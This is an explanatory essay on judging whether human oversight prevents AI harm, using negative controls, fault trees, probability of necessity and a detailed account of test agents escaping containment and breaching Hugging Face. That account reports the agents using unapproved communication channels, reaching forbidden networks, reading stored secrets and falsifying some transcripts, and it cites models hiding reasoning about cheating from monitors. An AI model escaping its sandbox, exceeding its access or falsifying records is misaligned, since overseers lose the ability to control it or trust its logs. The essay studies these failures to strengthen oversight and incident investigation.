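Vaccine studies face a problem similar to the one organisational maturity creates, because people who get vaccinated may also take more precautions. Infections in the first few days after a dose are a useful negative control, because the vaccine cannot yet protect anyone. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dagan and colleagues used negative controls in a study of Covid vaccines to better choose which characteristics to adjust for.

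In a study of authority over an AI agent, a suitable control might be hardware outages on servers the agent does not use. Suppose the maturity example has one deployment per firm and 1,000 firms in each group, and that 5% of mature firms and 15% of the others have such an outage in a year.

| | With authority | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe AI incidents | 36 (3.6%) | 84 (8.4%) | 0.43 |
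| Unrelated hardware outages | 70 (7%) | 130 (13%) | 0.54 |

Authority over the agent cannot prevent the outages, even though it appears to prevent almost half of them. Maturity is the likely reason for this apparent effect, and it probably explains at least part of the difference in AI incidents too.

Dividing the AI result by the outage result (0.43 / 0.54) removes only part of the bias. It gives 0.80, an apparent 20% reduction in severe harm, although authority has no effect in this example. Some bias remains because maturity reduces AI incidents fivefold and outages only threefold. A negative control can therefore reveal a bias without measuring it accurately. A researcher who finds such a bias could adjust for more facts about the firms, such as earlier audit results, and see whether the difference in outages disappears.

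Authority must also have no real effect on the control. Outages on servers that the agent uses would be a poor choice, because a clerk who halts a runaway agent may prevent it from overloading them. The hardware supplier's repair records would be a better source than the firms' own logs, since firms with more paperwork may log more outages.

Firms' own logs can sometimes help reveal reporting bias. If recorded outages also look milder at firms with documented authority, those firms may record more of their minor mishaps. The same reporting habits could explain why their AI incidents look mild.

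Researchers can also replace the treatment, rather than the outcome, with something that should have no effect. For example, a written record of who acts as the office fire warden should not affect what an AI agent does. If firms with such a record have milder AI incidents, good general management is a more likely explanation than the record itself.

Suppose instead that hardware outages are equally common in both groups. This is evidence against a large difference in maturity, but only if there are enough outages. With 20 outages in each group, the ratio is 1 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.86. That interval includes the ratio in the table, where maturity explained the whole difference between the groups.

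Even a precise estimate showing no difference in hardware outages would provide little evidence about confounders that do not affect hardware. In the earlier example, where firms gave most of their overseers to high-stakes systems, oversight halved severe harm but appeared to increase it by 46%. If 10% of firms had a hardware outage regardless of their system's stakes, outage rates would be the same with and without oversight. The negative control would then show no sign of bias, even though the estimated effect of oversight had the wrong sign.

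## What the investigation of a single incident can establish

The methods so far all compare groups of deployments. Accident investigators usually have only one accident to study, with no comparison group, yet they often identify its cause convincingly. Suppose a payment agent's log shows that a clerk pressed the halt button at 10:02, that the button did nothing, and that the payment went out at 10:10. An investigator can conclude from this log, without data from other firms, that a working button would have stopped the payment.

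That conclusion applies to one payment and doesn't show whether halt buttons reduce losses on average. It can be clear that the lack of an overseer caused one loss even if overseers do little good overall, perhaps because most rarely look at the screen. Oversight that halves severe harm on average may also have been useless in an accident that lasted nine seconds.

Investigators can manage without a comparison group because they know how the system works. A halted program sends no payments, so they can work out from the log most of what would have happened after a halt. Their knowledge of the system also comes from comparisons, but engineers made those long before the accident, whenever they stopped a program and watched the result.

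A statistician would reply that people are much harder to predict than programs. The investigator cannot tell from the log how often clerks with a working button press it in time, or how often they halt valid payments. The investigator is also studying this firm only because something went wrong there. A regulator deciding whether to require overseers needs the average over all firms, and one accident provides almost no evidence about that average.

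### But-for tests and fault trees

Lawyers and investigators often apply a but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the alleged cause. The answer depends on which change they imagine. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone there could use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. He might well have survived if someone had pressed the button earlier, but a lack of authority to stop the escalator did not cause his death.

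To blame a death or a loss on missing authority, an investigator has to show both that someone with the authority to stop the system would have used it in time and that the stop would have worked. Logs are usually much better evidence about the second point than the first.

Engineers draw fault trees to show how failures combine. In the invoice example, the money reaches the wrong account only if the agent misreads the invoice, no cap blocks the payment and nobody halts it. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss, so the missing cap and the missing halt both pass the but-for test. A cap or a halt would have saved the same money, so adding their benefits would count it twice.

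There may have been no halt because no alert arrived, the clerk was not looking, she had no authority, or the button was broken. Any one of these is enough to prevent a halt, so if the firm also lacked alerts, giving the clerk authority would have changed nothing. Suppose an alert arrives in 70% of cases, the clerk sees 80% of alerts, the button works 90% of the time, and she always acts if she can. Written authority then raises the chance of a halt from zero to about 50% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Investigators cannot get these percentages from one accident and need tests or records of many alerts.

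### Human-factors analysis for AI agents

A fault tree contains only the failures that the investigator thinks of. Aviation investigators use a checklist called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which directs them to unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision and the wider organisation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI agents and propose three kinds of cause:

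- **System factors** come from the agent's development, such as its training data, its standing instructions or the software that connects it to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** are the task, tools and information the agent had on that occasion.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They come last in the chain and arise from the other two.

If the payment agent misread an invoice, for example, the developer may have trained it on too few foreign invoices (system), the scan may have been blurred (context), and the agent may have mistaken a reference number for an account number (cognitive error). These are hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues say that testing them requires activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. An agent's written reasoning can also reveal what it was trying to do. But Ezell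 and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning is not conclusive.

These categories mainly describe the agent. An investigator interested in oversight would also want an equivalent of aviation's "unsafe supervision", covering what the overseer saw, what she could stop and what she decided.

### The probability of necessity

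The probability of necessity, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, links the average effect of oversight to the cause of a single accident. Take all the deployments that had no overseer and suffered severe harm. The probability of necessity is the share of them that would have escaped the harm with an overseer. If RR is the risk without oversight divided by the risk with it, then:

probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR

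Suppose severe harm occurs in 10% of deployments without oversight and 5% of those with it, so the risk ratio (RR) is 2. Out of 1,000 deployments without oversight, severe harm occurs in 100, but it would have occurred in only 50 if they had had oversight. The probability that oversight would have prevented the harm in any one of those 100 cases is therefore 1 − 1/2, or 50%.

The formula requires a fair comparison. In the earlier example of mature and less mature firms, it would give a probability of 57%, even though oversight prevented nothing.

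The formula also assumes that oversight never causes severe harm in a deployment that would otherwise have had none. If overseers would have prevented all 100 cases but caused 50 new ones, the risks would still be 10% and 5%, but the true probability of necessity would be 100%. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum for that probability.

The 50% probability that an overseer would have prevented the harm applies only when we know nothing else about the incident. Suppose 55 of the 100 incidents develop slowly and 45 are over in seconds, and overseers would have prevented 50 of the slow ones and none of the fast ones. An investigator who learns from the log that the harm built up over an hour should raise the probability to 91% (50/55). If the harm took nine seconds, the probability is zero. The details of a case therefore matter, as investigators say, but the 91% still comes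 from knowing how overseers perform in slow incidents generally.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives enough dates and times to examine several claims about oversight. Times are in UTC.

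| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unapproved communication channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
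| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is very strong because two companies' records match. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

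There is also good evidence that OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face on 11 July if OpenAI had stopped all of the tests by 10 July. The attack grew out of those tests, which began on 8 July, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The delay on 19 July also mattered. Agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including security credentials, about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and staff began to stop the tests only about five and a half hours after it. A halt within an hour would have prevented the agents from reading the secrets if it had reached every run involved. That would not have been trivial, because staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down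 another version.

Whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the breach is conjecture. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says they "could have". Neither document claims that an earlier response would have prevented the breach. The run in progress on 27 June was not the one that attacked Hugging Face. The tests were also interrupted in early July while staff fixed the faults they had found, and the breach still followed. An earlier stop would have helped only if it had led to a better diagnosis. It might have, because the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, but logs cannot show whether it would have.

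It is also unclear whether anyone lacked authority, so coding this incident as "no documented authority" would be a guess. OpenAI does not identify who would have made the final decision on 27 June. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were vague. But staff considered a stop and judged it unnecessary, so the problem looks more like a lack of information or poor judgement than a lack of authority.

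OpenAI also states that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors at the time, but they did not run on these tests. Running a monitor on saved transcripts is a sensible way to check the claim, but OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor for its retrospective review. If the current system includes those improvements, a good result on the same incident would be weaker evidence of how well it works. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the system raises.

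Paging staff does not by itself stop the activity, as the events of 27 June showed. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor had paged them a day before the breach and they had followed this rule, they would probably have prevented it. Both conditions are plausible, but neither has been tested in a comparable emergency.

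How much harm Hugging Face's response prevented is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and staff removed the attackers and rebuilt the affected machines. But Wijk and colleagues give other reasons the attack subsided. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and the agents had found little that helped them. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion spread over a weekend, so slow paging may have made it worse, but the disclosure does not give the response time.

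Most of the evidence about detection and response comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside their scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say they flagged any important redactions. The researchers found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see.

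Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot fully assess the task, one of the contextual factors that Ezell and colleagues list. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an inquiry, objects to redactions in OpenAI's report and calls the company's failure to take more drastic action "reckless".

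### Knight Capital and the assumed 0.15

Srivastava and Sah's estimate that stronger oversight would have cut Knight Capital's 2012 loss from $440 million to about $74 million seems to answer a but-for question, but most of the answer comes from an assumption. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* applies its three-part loss formula, whose middle term is the chance that a failure causes harm (the propagation rate):

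- **Actual event:** $440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million, so P(failure) ≈ 0.98.
- **Stronger oversight:** 0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million.

The $500 million is an estimate of the most the firm could have lost. The 0.15 is an assumed propagation rate, which Srivastava and Sah justify only by saying that it is consistent with the direction they expect. Nothing else changes between the two lines, so the 83% reduction is just 1 − 0.15/0.9. Other assumptions give very different results:

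| Assumed propagation rate | Expected loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $25 million | 94% |
| 0.15 | $74 million | 83% |
| 0.30 | $147 million | 67% |
| 0.60 | $294 million | 33% |

There is some reason to prefer a propagation rate of 0.30. Srivastava and Sah set the level of automation in the actual event at 0.9 and use the same number as the propagation rate. They set the level of automation under stronger oversight at 0.3, so using that number as the propagation rate would give an expected loss of $147 million, twice their figure.

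The failure probability of 0.98 is no better supported, because we cannot infer how likely a loss was from a single occurrence. A fault with a one-in-ten chance of occurring would still have cost $440 million on the day it occurred. Srivastava and Sah also calculate that better testing would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, assuming that it would cut the failure probability to 0.1. Testing appears more effective than oversight only because of the two numbers they chose.

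The $74 million is an average over imagined repetitions of that morning, in which most failures cost nothing and about 15% cost $500 million, so it does not describe what would have happened on the actual day.

The timeline is a better basis for a but-for claim. At the average rate of loss over the 45 minutes, a halt after 20 minutes would have saved about $244 million. Staff did eventually halt the system, so somebody had the power to do it, but the timeline cannot show how much sooner a better-organised firm would have noticed the fault and acted. Timed drills, or records of how quickly other trading firms have halted faulty software, would be more useful evidence of that.

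### Hindsight and the stops nobody investigates

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The alert of 27 June looks ominous now, but at the time staff saw suspicious activity coming from tests that were supposed to involve hacking. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If, for example, one in 200 precedes a breach, stopping for every alert would interrupt 199 harmless runs for each breach it prevents. That may be worthwhile with a dangerous model, but an investigation of the one bad case would not show how many harmless runs would be interrupted.

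An investigator could reduce hindsight bias by showing the alert to experienced responders who do not know the outcome, mixed in with alerts that were not followed by an incident, and asking which runs they would stop. The responders should see only the information that was available at the time.

Investigators also rarely study successes. Suppose 100 agents begin to misbehave and overseers stop 95 of them in time. If investigators examine only the five that cause harm, they will find that oversight failed every time. They would find the same if overseers had stopped only ten and investigators had examined five of the other 90.

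Whether outsiders learn of a failure can depend on whom it harms. The blog post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about the severe internal failures at OpenAI only because OpenAI's agents hacked another company. If a supervisor had caught the agents before they got out, there might have been no public report of her success.

Despite these limits, one well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The Hugging Face breach proves that agents under test can harm an outside company. It also shows one way oversight can fail. An alert reached staff who did not stop the run, and the tests later restarted before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Knight Capital's loss shows that people who can halt a system may still take 45 minutes to do it. Engineers can fix such problems without knowing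 how common they are, but they need that information to decide which to fix first. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. The breach was therefore not the only one of its kind, but disclosures from three companies are not enough to estimate how often such breaches happen.

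### What investigators would need companies to keep

Existing laws did not guarantee an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons.

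GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specifying which data developers must preserve, and checking that they carry out their planned fixes. Of these measures, reporting near misses would help most with the shortage of investigated cases in which oversight worked, because a near miss often includes a successful intervention. Companies may be reluctant to report near misses, so GovAI suggests testing legal protections for those that report early and candidly.

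METR published its own proposal a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether training encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR also suggests narrower early investigations that publish the basic facts.

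Such access currently depends on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the breach did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

METR's questions are mostly about why the agents misbehaved. To learn why nobody stopped them, investigators would need the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve, including oversight structures, documented safeguards and procedures for approving or escalating decisions. Perez found that none of the forty governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies what to preserve after a stop or when a system may restart. The restart on 7 July illustrates why both matter.

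For each serious alert, a company could record who was on duty, what they saw, which systems they could stop, what they decided and why, and who approved any restart. Keeping the same record for alerts that proved harmless would let investigators judge a decision against others made with similar information. It would also give researchers the denominator they need to begin to estimate how often people who can stop a system do so in time.
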